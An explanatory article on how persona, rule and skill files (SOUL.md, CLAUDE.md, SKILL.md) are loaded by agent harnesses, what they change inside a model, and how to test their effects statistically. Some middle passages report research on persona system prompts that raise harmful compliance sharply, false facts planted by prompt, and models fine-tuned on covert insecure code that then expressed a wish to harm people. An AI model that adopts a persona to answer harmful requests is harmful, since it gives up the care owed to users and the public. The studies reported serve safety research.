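# Persona and Skill Files: What Plain Instruction Files Change in a Language Model's Behaviour, and What They Do Not

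## What instruction files are and how they reach the model

An instruction file is a plain text document that a person gives a language model to change how the model behaves. Most run from a few lines to a few hundred and are written in Markdown, a light notation in which a hash sign marks a heading and a dash marks a list item. People use them to give an AI agent (a language model that runs tools and carries out tasks as well as answering) a name and a temperament, to supply the procedure for a job, or to set out the conventions of a software project. Anyone who can type can write one. The model itself stays as its maker released it, so people ask how much a file can alter its manner of speaking, its competence, its choices, or anything that could be called character.

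A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate what is likely to come next in a text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Training sets the weights and they do not change afterwards, so two users with opposite persona files are running the same weights.

The difference between those two users is the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next word. The context has a size limit, called the context window, and Anthropic now offers a window of a million tokens on most of its recent models. The model has no other input and keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness (the software around the model that loads files, runs tools and manages the conversation) supplies the whole text again for each call.

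The harness also labels each part of the context with a role. The system prompt is the text that the operator (whoever deploys the model) places before the conversation. User messages, the model's replies and tool results follow, each with its own label. Vendors train their models to give the system prompt more authority than a user message, so a file's label can affect how much authority the model gives its instructions.

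Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, usually on examples of the desired behaviour. It requires data, computing power and access to the weights or to a vendor's training service. Vendors use it, among other methods, to produce the default assistant character, which is the manner and values a model shows when no instruction file specifies otherwise. After its first round of training, on an enormous body of text, a model will continue a sermon as readily as a forum quarrel. Later rounds turn it into a courteous and rather careful helper, so an instruction file always works on top of an existing character. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of live agents, distinguishes the provider's influence, through training and system-level constraints, from the owner's, through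 instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings.

### Persona files, rule files and skill files

A persona file describes who the model is and how it speaks. The best-known example is the SOUL.md of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model of the user's choice to chat channels, stored memory and tools. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Its short sections on core truths, boundaries, "vibe" and continuity tell the agent to have opinions, skip flattering openers, look for the answer before asking, and keep private things out of shared spaces. The last lines invite the agent to rewrite the file, provided it tells the user. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends short, sharp rules and warns against employee-handbook phrases about professionalism, which it says produce mush. Hermes Agent, made by the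 company Nous Research, also uses a SOUL.md file. The sample in Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* casts the agent as a pragmatic senior engineer, then lists points of style, habits to avoid (sycophancy, hype) and a preference for simple systems over clever ones. Some people also compile persona files from a real person's messages and writings.

A rule file holds standing rules for a project, such as how to build and test the code, how to name things, and which folders to leave alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, while coding tools from several vendors use AGENTS.md. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines and making rules specific enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than a request to format code properly.

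The division between these two kinds is a convention. Nous Research's rule of thumb is to put instructions that should apply everywhere in SOUL.md and those specific to a project in AGENTS.md. A user can still put a rule about tone in CLAUDE.md, and many probably do.

A skill file explains how to do one kind of task. It is always named SKILL.md and sits in its own folder. The file starts with frontmatter, a few labelled fields between two lines of dashes. The important ones are a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows and contains the instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts, which the body points to and the model opens or runs only if it needs them. Anthropic recommends a body of under 500 lines and suggests writing a skill when a section of CLAUDE.md has grown from a fact into a procedure.

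### Where the formats came from

All these files developed from the role prompt. Users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, soon learned to open a chat by asking the model to act as a travel guide or a Linux terminal. They had to repeat the request in every new chat until July 2023, when OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which a user wrote once and the software added to each new conversation. Coding tools put such instructions in files that a team could keep beside its code. Cursor had .cursorrules and GitHub Copilot had copilot-instructions.md, and CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md followed.

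Rule files grow over time, and all of their text occupies the context even when the task doesn't need it. Anthropic's Agent Skills, announced in October 2025, addressed this by loading procedures on demand. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), published that same month, reports that the harness injects a skill's instructions into the main conversation rather than running a separate process or sub-agent. The format spread quickly. In December the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the text that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses to introduce skills to its model, and by the end of the year Anthropic had declared the format an open standard. Willison found the specification short enough to read in a few minutes but loose in places, and that looseness helps explain why harnesses still differ.

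When Shapira and colleagues ran their trial in February 2026, OpenClaw stored an agent's whole configuration in a set of workspace files. These held the persona (SOUL.md), operating instructions (AGENTS.md), notes on tools (TOOLS.md), the agent's name (IDENTITY.md) and facts about the owner (USER.md). A one-time onboarding dialogue filled them in. The agent could edit all of them, including its own operating instructions.

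### What loads, when, and under which role

In Claude Code, the harness places Anthropic's system prompt at the start of the context before the user types anything. This prompt, which the user never sees, takes about 4,200 tokens in the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. The harness then collects the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it, along with any personal or company-wide ones. It joins them end to end, broadest scope first, and no file replaces another. The joined text enters as a user message directly after the system prompt, not as part of it. Anthropic describes this text as context and does not guarantee that the model will follow it strictly. For users who want to block an action outright, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

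The list of available skills also loads at this stage, but it contains only their names and descriptions. Anthropic puts it at about 450 tokens in the same sample session. By default, the list can take up to 1% of the context window. If it is too long, the harness keeps all the names and drops the descriptions of the least-used skills. An author can hide a skill from the list so that only the user can start it.

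When the user's request fits a skill's description, the model calls a tool to load the skill, and the harness adds the body of SKILL.md to the conversation as a single message, which stays there. The user can also force a skill to load by typing its name after a slash. The model chooses skills from descriptions of a sentence or two, so a poorly worded description can keep it from loading an excellent body. Some rule files also load on demand, such as a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory, which loads when the model first works with a file there.

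Other harnesses put the same kinds of text elsewhere. Hermes puts SOUL.md at the very start of the system prompt, verbatim and unwrapped, in place of the built-in identity. OpenClaw builds a new system prompt for every run and normally includes SOUL.md in a section named Project Context. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, however, SOUL.md is sent as developer instructions, a role OpenAI provides for application builders, and sub-agents do not inherit it, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*. An owner who delegates work to sub-agents may therefore get results from a model that never received the persona. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes that the main agent does not choose to read SOUL.md, because the text is already in the prompt when its turn begins. The agent does choose whether to read the body of a skill.

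| Text | Harness | When it enters | How it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Hermes | Start of session | First slot of the system prompt |
| SOUL.md | OpenClaw | Every run | Project Context section of the system prompt |
| SOUL.md | OpenClaw on Codex | Every turn | Developer instructions |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code | Start of session | User message after the system prompt |
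| AGENTS.md | Hermes | Start of session | System prompt, after the skills guidance |
| Skill body | Claude Code | When the model or user invokes it | One message in the conversation |
| Skill body | OpenClaw | When the model opens the file | Result of a file-reading tool |

These arrangements change from month to month. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still described Claude Code as ignoring AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md imported it. Current versions of Claude Code read AGENTS.md directly, but by default only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, Hermes loads only one type of project rule file per session, the first it finds in the order .hermes.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .cursorrules. A repository with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md can therefore give the model different instructions in Claude Code and Hermes.

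Nor is the text in the context always the text on the disk. Claude Code strips certain comments out of CLAUDE.md, and a skill can contain a shell command that the harness runs beforehand, pasting in the output where the command stood. OpenClaw cuts files off at a default of 20,000 characters each; OpenClaw's *System prompt* of May 2026 had the limit at 12,000. Timing matters as well. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, the harness does not re-read CLAUDE.md on every turn, so an edit in the middle of a session usually waits for the next one. Hermes behaves likewise. Someone who edits a persona file, sees no change and concludes that persona files do nothing may simply have been talking to a model with the old text. (Loss of a file during a long session is a separate problem.)

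### A worked example

Suppose a baker runs OpenClaw, without Codex, and keeps this six-line SOUL.md:

```
# Who you are
You are Wren, assistant to a small bakery. Your humour is dry.
Answer in three sentences or fewer unless asked for more.
Never open by praising the question.
Say plainly when you are unsure.
Keep customers' details out of group chats.
```

She also has one skill, in skills/allergen-label/SKILL.md:

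```
---
name: allergen-label
description: Writes an allergen label for a baked product. Use when the user wants a label for something on sale.
---
1. If the ingredient list is missing, ask for it.
2. List the ingredients by weight, heaviest first.
3. Put every allergen in capitals.
4. End with "Made in a kitchen that handles nuts."
```

Before she types anything, the system prompt looks roughly like this, with square brackets standing for longer passages:

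```
[guidance on tools, a safety reminder]
[an instruction to open the SKILL.md of a fitting skill with the read tool]
<available_skills>
  <skill>
    <name>allergen-label</name>
    <description>Writes an allergen label for a baked product. Use when the user wants a label for something on sale.</description>
    <location>skills/allergen-label/SKILL.md</location>
    <version>sha256:...</version>
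  </skill>
</available_skills>
[working directory, documentation, other workspace files]
SOUL.md
# Who you are
You are Wren, assistant to a small bakery. Your humour is dry.
[the other four lines]
```

She asks when to take the butter out for tomorrow's croissants. The harness adds her question below the system prompt, and the model receives nothing else. The system prompt contains all six persona lines but only the skill's entry in the list. The skill's four numbered steps are not in the context, so they cannot affect the answer.

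In a fresh session, the baker asks for a label for the almond tart. The first call to the model contains the same system prompt, followed by her new question. This time the model will probably output a request to read skills/allergen-label/SKILL.md. The harness fetches the file, appends its full text as a tool result and calls the model again. The context now contains the list, the persona, the baker's question, the request for the file and the four steps, in that order. The model uses this context to write its reply, presumably a short, dry request for the ingredients. Without the file, it would have written a label from its general knowledge, in Wren's voice and quite possibly without the line about nuts.

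If she then asks about the croissants in the same session, the four steps normally remain in the context above her question, even though they are irrelevant to it.

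## What the text does inside the model

Whether those leftover steps influence an answer about croissants depends on attention, which carries information from one part of the context to another. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, where a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which multiplies each vector by large tables of weights. The vectors these parts produce are the model's activations. The model uses the newest token's activations at the last layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

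In attention, the model computes a key and a value for every earlier token, and a query for the token it is processing. The key serves as a label, and the value is the content that can be passed on. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added to the current activations. When Wren's reply about the butter begins, the query will probably match the keys from "Your humour is dry" fairly well and those from "Put every allergen in capitals" poorly. This is a simplification, since a real model runs many such matches in parallel in every layer. The file adds keys and values but does not change the weights that compute them.

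Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt affects later tokens only through attention. Text added after the file contributes its own attention keys, so the file's share of attention can shrink as a session grows.

### The file as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves, with a short piece of algebra, that any effect a file has at a given layer could be reproduced exactly by changing the model's weights.

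Take one token at one layer. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the MLP when the file is absent, and a + d the vector it passes when the file is present, so that d is the file's whole contribution at that point. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W. With the file, the product is W(a + d). To get the same product without the file, someone would have to add a matrix D to the weights such that

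(W + D)a = W(a + d)

Multiplying out gives Wa + Da = Wa + Wd, so D must turn a into Wd. This matrix does it:

D = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying D by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa)/|a|², which equals Wd because aᵀa equals |a|².

The calculation is short when each vector has only two numbers. Let W be diag(1, 2), the matrix that keeps the first number and doubles the second, and let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1).

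```
With the file:      a + d = (1, 1)      W(a + d) = (1, 2)

Without the file:   Wd = (0, 2)

                    D = [0 0]     W + D = [1 0]     (W + D)a = (1, 2)
                        [2 0]             [2 2]
```

Many other matrices would also work, but this one changes W the least, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. Real layers also add their input to their output, so they need a second correction, which is a vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer model they had trained to fit linear functions, and the two calculations agreed to about a millionth.

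Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They asked a small Gemma 3 model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They gave a second copy no request and instead recalculated its weights before every token. At 32-bit precision, the two copies chose the same tokens throughout. At 16-bit precision, the basic formula for recalculating the weights reproduced 87.5% of the tokens, and a more stable version reproduced them all.

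The recalculation is necessary because each D fits only one token. Suppose the next token in the worked example has a = (0, 1) and the file again contributes d = (0, 1). The correct result is W(0, 2) = (0, 4). The old D gives (0, 2), which is what the model would compute with no file. Once the user removes the file, d is zero, so D is zero too. The hardware never carries out the update. As Dherin and colleagues explain, the update is a different calculation that would have had the same output.

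A fixed change to the weights can reproduce part of an instruction's effect, but unlike the instruction, it does not adapt to the text that follows. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, averaged the token-by-token updates into a single lasting patch for the same Gemma model. On adding or multiplying a list of numbers, the patched model did as well without the instruction as the original did with it (both scored 100%). The patched model scored lower on translating French words (92.7% against 97.4%) and much lower on naming a country's capital (47.6% against 79.0%). Patches that stored new facts also lost much of their accuracy when the researchers rephrased the questions.

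The theorem does not show whether a file's effect is deep, because it holds for any text and any weights, including a model's random weights before training. A file that only switches the spelling from American to British and a file that makes an agent willing to deceive customers both have an equivalent D. The likeness to training is also weaker than it looks. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training, but they concede that the same rewriting works for any series of added changes. Their better evidence is an experiment, again with linear functions, in which the implicit updates and real fine-tuning reduced the model's error in similar ways.

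### Traits as directions in the activations

To find out what a particular file does, researchers have to measure the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) searched the activations for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the procedure starts with five instructions that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite. Each instruction goes in front of 20 questions, and the model answers every combination ten times, which makes 1,000 answers on each side. An LLM judge, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric, then selects the answers that show the trait or its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

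Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs, a technique called activation steering, makes the trait appear in the output, so the vector is a cause of the behaviour as well as a sign of it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that system prompts, examples in the context and training data all move a model along these vectors. It also reports that the "evil" vector breaks down into finer features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which also activate on such passages in ordinary training text.

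A short instruction can change a small model's behaviour substantially. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted three models of 3 to 8 billion weights for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the average judge score for the trait in the models' answers ranged from 71.6 to 95.7 out of 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a way to measure the shift before the model writes anything, by taking the activations at the last token of a custom system prompt and measuring how far they point along each persona vector. However, the length of the prompt influenced this measurement, so two persona files that ask for the same trait, one in a sentence and the other in five, could get different scores just because of their length.

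The names of the vectors also deserve some caution. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which applies seven of them to models that give advice, treats them as operational readouts rather than psychological assessments. Its sycophancy vector barely distinguished cases in which pushback was central from cases in which it was absent (0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, the labels are probably not arbitrary. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that the arrangement of trait directions inside a model matches crowd-sourced impressions of human personality well, and that the model's two main axes correspond to warmth and competence.

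A reading along a persona vector shows that a file has changed more than a few stock phrases, but it comes from one kind of situation, usually a single question and answer. A model that scores high on impoliteness after a line about bluntness might become tactful again as soon as a customer is upset. The reading at the end of the system prompt would be the same whether or not it did.

### The Assistant Axis

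A persona file usually describes a whole character rather than one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped such characters in three models with downloadable weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and used a language model to help write five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations separately for full and partial performances. One role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

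They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first direction had characters such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster at one end and the reviewer, the analyst and the consultant at the other. The model's default character was almost at the far end of the second group. The Assistant Axis is calculated more simply, by subtracting the average activations of the roles the model had fully adopted from those of the default assistant, and it points in much the same direction. A version of Gemma that had not yet been through post-training (the later rounds of training) had nearly the same main directions, so post-training seems to have given the assistant a position along directions that already existed.

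Models given a system prompt for a role close to the assistant's end, such as lawyer, researcher or debugger, typically helped in that capacity but still identified themselves as an AI. When asked its name under a debugger prompt, Qwen said it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's end and repeated the same prompt and question, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. "You are Wren, assistant to a small bakery" is presumably also a role close to the assistant's end, so it may well change the model's name and jokes but leave its default assistant character mostly unchanged.

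Text can move a model much further when someone writes it for that purpose. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question with a system prompt that cast the model as a person likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant's end of the axis reduced harmful answers considerably. Keeping activations from falling below their usual level on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation, because the demon was more harmful than the angel even though both lay about equally far out.

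The conversation also moves the model along the axis. The researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, and gave the model under study no system prompt. Coding and writing help kept it close to its default. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved it steadily away, which the researchers call persona drift. This drift happened in all three models with all three simulated users. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but predicted little of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore looks more like a response to the current request than a setting that a file fixes at the start.

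One of their cases shows this with a persona. The first message told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice while its activations were far from their usual position. Then the user asked for a series of ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The activations moved back into the assistant's range, although the broker's instructions were still in the context. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

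These results come from medium-sized models without reasoning, talking to simulated users. Lu and colleagues did not test the frontier systems that most agents run on. They also doubt that one straight line can capture everything about the assistant, some of which may be in the weights without showing in the activations.

### Steering that mimics a prompt

Role vectors are averages over answers in the role's own words, so some of the distance between a pirate's vector and an analyst's comes from their different vocabularies. Heyman and Vandeputte avoided this problem by holding the words constant. They had a model write an answer under an instruction and recorded its activations, then fed it the same answer without the instruction and recorded the activations again. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the instruction's contribution at each token.

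The instruction's contribution was strong on some tokens and very weak on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. The researchers trained a replacement that still uses a single direction per layer but sets the strength for each token based on its activations. The table gives average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with the steering strength set so that the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

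| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Persona vector, equal push, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to mimic the prompt, varying push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to mimic the prompt, equal push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to mimic the prompt, varying push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

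Steering with the varying push in every layer matched or beat the instruction on all three models. For sycophancy in the smallest model, steering produced activations that, from the tenth layer on, were closer to those under the original instruction than the activations under a reworded instruction were. Heyman and Vandeputte report similar trends for other models and traits. An equal push in all layers (fourth row) also did well, apparently because later layers partly rearranged it. Prompts do not push equally in all layers, so a matching score does not show that steering works the way a prompt does.

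Instructions about format were harder to imitate. On requests such as a set number of sections, four models complied in 61.8% to 85.7% of cases when given the instruction itself, but in only 22.3% to 47.5% when given the single-layer replacement that mimicked the prompt's activations. For several types of instruction, training the replacement barely reduced its error. Some of these requests contain a number that a fixed direction cannot express. In a SOUL.md, a line about temperament may therefore act as something like a single push on the activations, repeated wherever it is relevant. A line such as "Answer in three sentences or fewer" needs a more complicated change inside the model, even though most people would call it the more superficial instruction.

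### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a general account, the persona selection model, of why a few lines of text can make a model adopt a whole manner. During pre-training, the first round of training, the model learns to simulate many real and fictional characters, because predicting what a person will write next requires some understanding of what that person is like. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares the Assistant to a character in a story that the AI generates.

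On this account, a persona file is evidence about who is speaking. It makes some of the characters the model learned in training more likely and others less likely. Wren may therefore also show traits that usually accompany dry humour and short answers in the training text, even if the file doesn't include them. This would explain why a six-line file can affect replies on subjects it never mentions.

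But most of the support comes from training. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also expressed a wish to harm people. This wider effect disappeared when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues argue that sabotage suggests a malicious character, whereas writing insecure code on request suggests an obliging one. The activation studies also fit the account, since prompts and training move a model along the same vectors. They are not independent support, though, because Jack Lindsey, one of the account's three proponents, also co-wrote *Persona Vectors* and *The Assistant Axis*.

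The proponents are unsure how complete the account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral engine that simulates characters, and only the characters have goals. At the other end, the model is an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might have added a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no character has that aim. The proponents also expect post-training to keep growing, which could make future models less like a cast of characters, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

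One of their own experiments counts against the purest version of the engine view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue, in which the user was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless sum about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which led to the dice sum, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the version without post-training split close to evenly. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, and they could presumably affect Wren's lines too.

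A persona file could therefore work in two ways. Either the model selects Wren, with whatever values it expects such a character to have, or the default assistant remains and plays Wren as an actor would, keeping its own values. Marks and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, and the debugger that still called itself Qwen looks like an example. We would expect the same dry, three-sentence reply about the butter in both cases. The replies would differ only where Wren, as the file describes her, would make a different choice from the default assistant.

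## How to test what a file changed, and how deeply

A test of Wren's file therefore has to include choices of that kind. A surface change affects the model's wording, tone or self-description but not its choices. A deep change affects its choices, extends to situations the file does not mention and persists under pressure. One file can produce both. Wren's dry humour may never affect a decision, while the instruction "Say plainly when you are unsure" could affect many.

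### Six tests

The table applies six tests to that line about being unsure.

| Test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Asks the model about the trait | "Do you tell people when you are unsure?" |
| Conduct when the trait is not mentioned | Sets an ordinary task in which the trait would make a difference | "How many croissants will I sell on Saturday?" |
| Transfer | Sets a kind of task the file does not cover | The model fills in a supplier's form and has no figure for one field |
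| Resistance to pressure | Argues, insists or offers a reason to drop the trait | "I have no time for maybes. Will this dough keep until Monday, yes or no?" |
| Duration | Repeats the conduct test late in a long session | The croissant question again after sixty messages |
| Removal | Repeats the conduct test in a fresh session without the file | The croissant question with no SOUL.md |

Asking a model to describe itself is the easiest test and the weakest, because the model can take its answer from the file. A model with "Say plainly when you are unsure" in its context can repeat the line without acting on it. Personality questionnaires have the same weakness.

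A conduct test needs to measure behaviour specific to the trait, because a persona can change what a model does without reliably producing the trait it names. *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark that gives models personas and has them trade shares, compared persona and no-persona runs 24 times and found a significant difference in the models' actions every time. But loss aversion, measured as a stronger tendency to hold after bad results than after good ones, exceeded the no-persona level in only two of eight cases.

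A file's effect can also transfer to new tasks without resisting pressure. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One of their methods was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted model generally used the false fact in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, unless the fact was absurd. But it often gave the fact up when the researchers told it to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against it over four turns.

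A trait might hold up under pressure better than a false fact, because Llama's training data includes plenty of text about oven temperatures and nothing comparable that contradicts dry humour. A tester should also decide beforehand which kinds of pressure should change the model's behaviour. Wren's file allows longer answers on request, so a model that gives one when the baker insists has followed the file.

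Every instruction file fails the removal test because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The test therefore distinguishes files from training, which does change the weights, but it doesn't show how deeply a file changed behaviour while it was loaded. The test also requires a fresh session with no saved notes from earlier ones. Earlier replies in Wren's voice, or notes the agent saved to its memory, are text too, and they can keep the manner going after SOUL.md is removed.

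### Writing the tests first

Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends starting with the tests. "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them," she wrote in advice that Willison quoted in December 2024. In her procedure, a developer collects messages on which the model's default behaviour is wrong and finds a system prompt that corrects it. The developer then looks for messages where the prompt now applies when it shouldn't, fixes the prompt, adds more messages to the collection, and repeats the process.

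Starting from failures keeps an author from crediting a file with something the model already did. For example, the default assistant may well admit that it can't forecast Saturday's croissants. If it does, Wren's line adds nothing there. But after several rounds, the file is fitted to the messages used to test it, so estimating its effect requires new messages.

### A fair comparison

The basic test is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the file, then compare each pair of results. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, built their pairs from real chat logs in which users had given the model a role. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role, such as the words "as a data scientist", and discarded tasks that still hinted at it. The first replies are the easiest to interpret. After that,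 the user responds to two different answers and the conversations diverge, so a difference at the fifth turn combines the file's direct effect with the effects of earlier differences in the conversation.

A file also makes the model's input longer, and length alone can affect a model. A control file of about the same length on an irrelevant subject helps separate this effect from that of the file's content. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public skill files on web-development projects, in 117 pairings where the skill suited the project. They ran each model with no skill, with the matching skill, and with an irrelevant skill whose length was within 5% of the matching skill's. They measured changes in the percentage of tasks that the model solved within two attempts.

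| Model | Matching skill against none | Irrelevant skill against none | Matching against irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Compared with the control, the skills' advice looks harmless or slightly useful for Qwen, and its loss seems to come from the extra text. Without the control, that loss would have looked like the result of bad advice. Yang and Fan conclude that the content misled GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, but those effects are small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's overall loss includes zero.

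Choosing a control for a persona file is harder. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced part of a character profile with the same part of someone else's, which kept the format and length. The score stayed close to the score with that part removed, as it should with a good control, but the paper notes that a mismatched profile may itself interfere. So a page about the history of rye bread would be a safer control for Wren than a page about a cheerful assistant called Robin.

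Other controls can show which part of a file causes an effect. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, studied a skill that tells a model to try to prove its own code wrong, as the philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to do with their theories. He compared the full skill with its section headings alone and with an equally long page of general good-practice advice. A very small model, given eight attempts per problem, solved 34.8% of problems with no skill and 56.7% with either the full skill or the headings alone. It scored only about two points lower with the general advice, so the Popperian procedure had no measurable benefit of its own.

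Testers should also try several wordings of both the file and the test questions, because a result from one wording may not hold for others. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) found that paraphrasing or renaming a skill largely preserved its effect, while putting different content under the old name eliminated the largest gains. Persona effects seem more sensitive to wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes, including tolerance for risk, shifted the answers of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In all six models they compared, the pattern of effects from one wording predicted answers under a new wording less well than a pattern they estimated afresh.

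Results from one model may not hold for another. Yang and Fan compared which skills helped on which projects and found almost no correlation between models (at most 0.12 in either direction). One database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on a project by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22. With three runs per combination, some of this disagreement is probably noise.

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they can't replace more tasks. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, averaged three runs into one value per task, because 17 tasks run three times each give 17 independent observations, not 51. He estimated that detecting a ten-point effect 80% of the time would take 120 to 200 tasks. He also writes that extra repeats barely help, which seems too strong, because in his own simulation going from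 three runs per task to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

The tasks must leave room for the file to change the result. Agents either always passed or always failed most of Khatri's tasks, and the borderline tasks differed between Claude Code and Codex, so a tester has to choose tasks separately for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.1% of İşcan's problems without a skill, which left little room for improvement.

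Finally, a tester should measure things the file was not meant to change. In Ji and colleagues' study, personas made most models' answers more expert in content. But in all eight models, they also lowered the share of answers that met every explicit constraint, such as a word count or a forbidden keyword, by 17 to 30 points. Scoring only expertise would have missed this drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell by 17 points with no gain in expert depth.

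### A worked example

Suppose the baker's nephew writes 200 test messages and marks each reply as passing or failing, once with Wren's file and once without.

| | Passes with the file | Fails with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the file | 88 | 12 |
| Fails without the file | 30 | 70 |

The file moved 30 items in the wanted direction and 12 in the other. The pass rate rose from 50% to 59%, a gain of (30 − 12)/200, or 9 points. The uncertainty depends mostly on the 42 items that changed:

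```
standard error = √(30 + 12 − (30 − 12)²/200) / 200 = √40.38 / 200 = 0.032

95% interval   = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.032 = 0.03 to 0.15
```

The file's true effect on messages of this kind is therefore plausibly from 3 to 15 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired passes and failures, leaves out the 158 items that stayed the same and uses only the 42 that changed. If the file had no effect, about as many items should change one way as the other. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the statistic as (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of items that changed in each direction. Here it is 18²/42, or 7.7. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 one time in twenty and 7.7 less than one time in a hundred, so the nephew can be fairly confident that the file had some effect.

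If he had treated the results as two separate groups of 200 instead of as pairs, the interval would have run from about −1 to 19 points, and he could not have ruled out zero. For scores on a scale, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a paired t-test if the differences are roughly normal.

Reading the 12 items that got worse one by one may reveal something they have in common. Running the no-file condition twice also helps, because it shows how much the results vary without a file. If 20 items change between those two runs, much of the 42 is ordinary variation.

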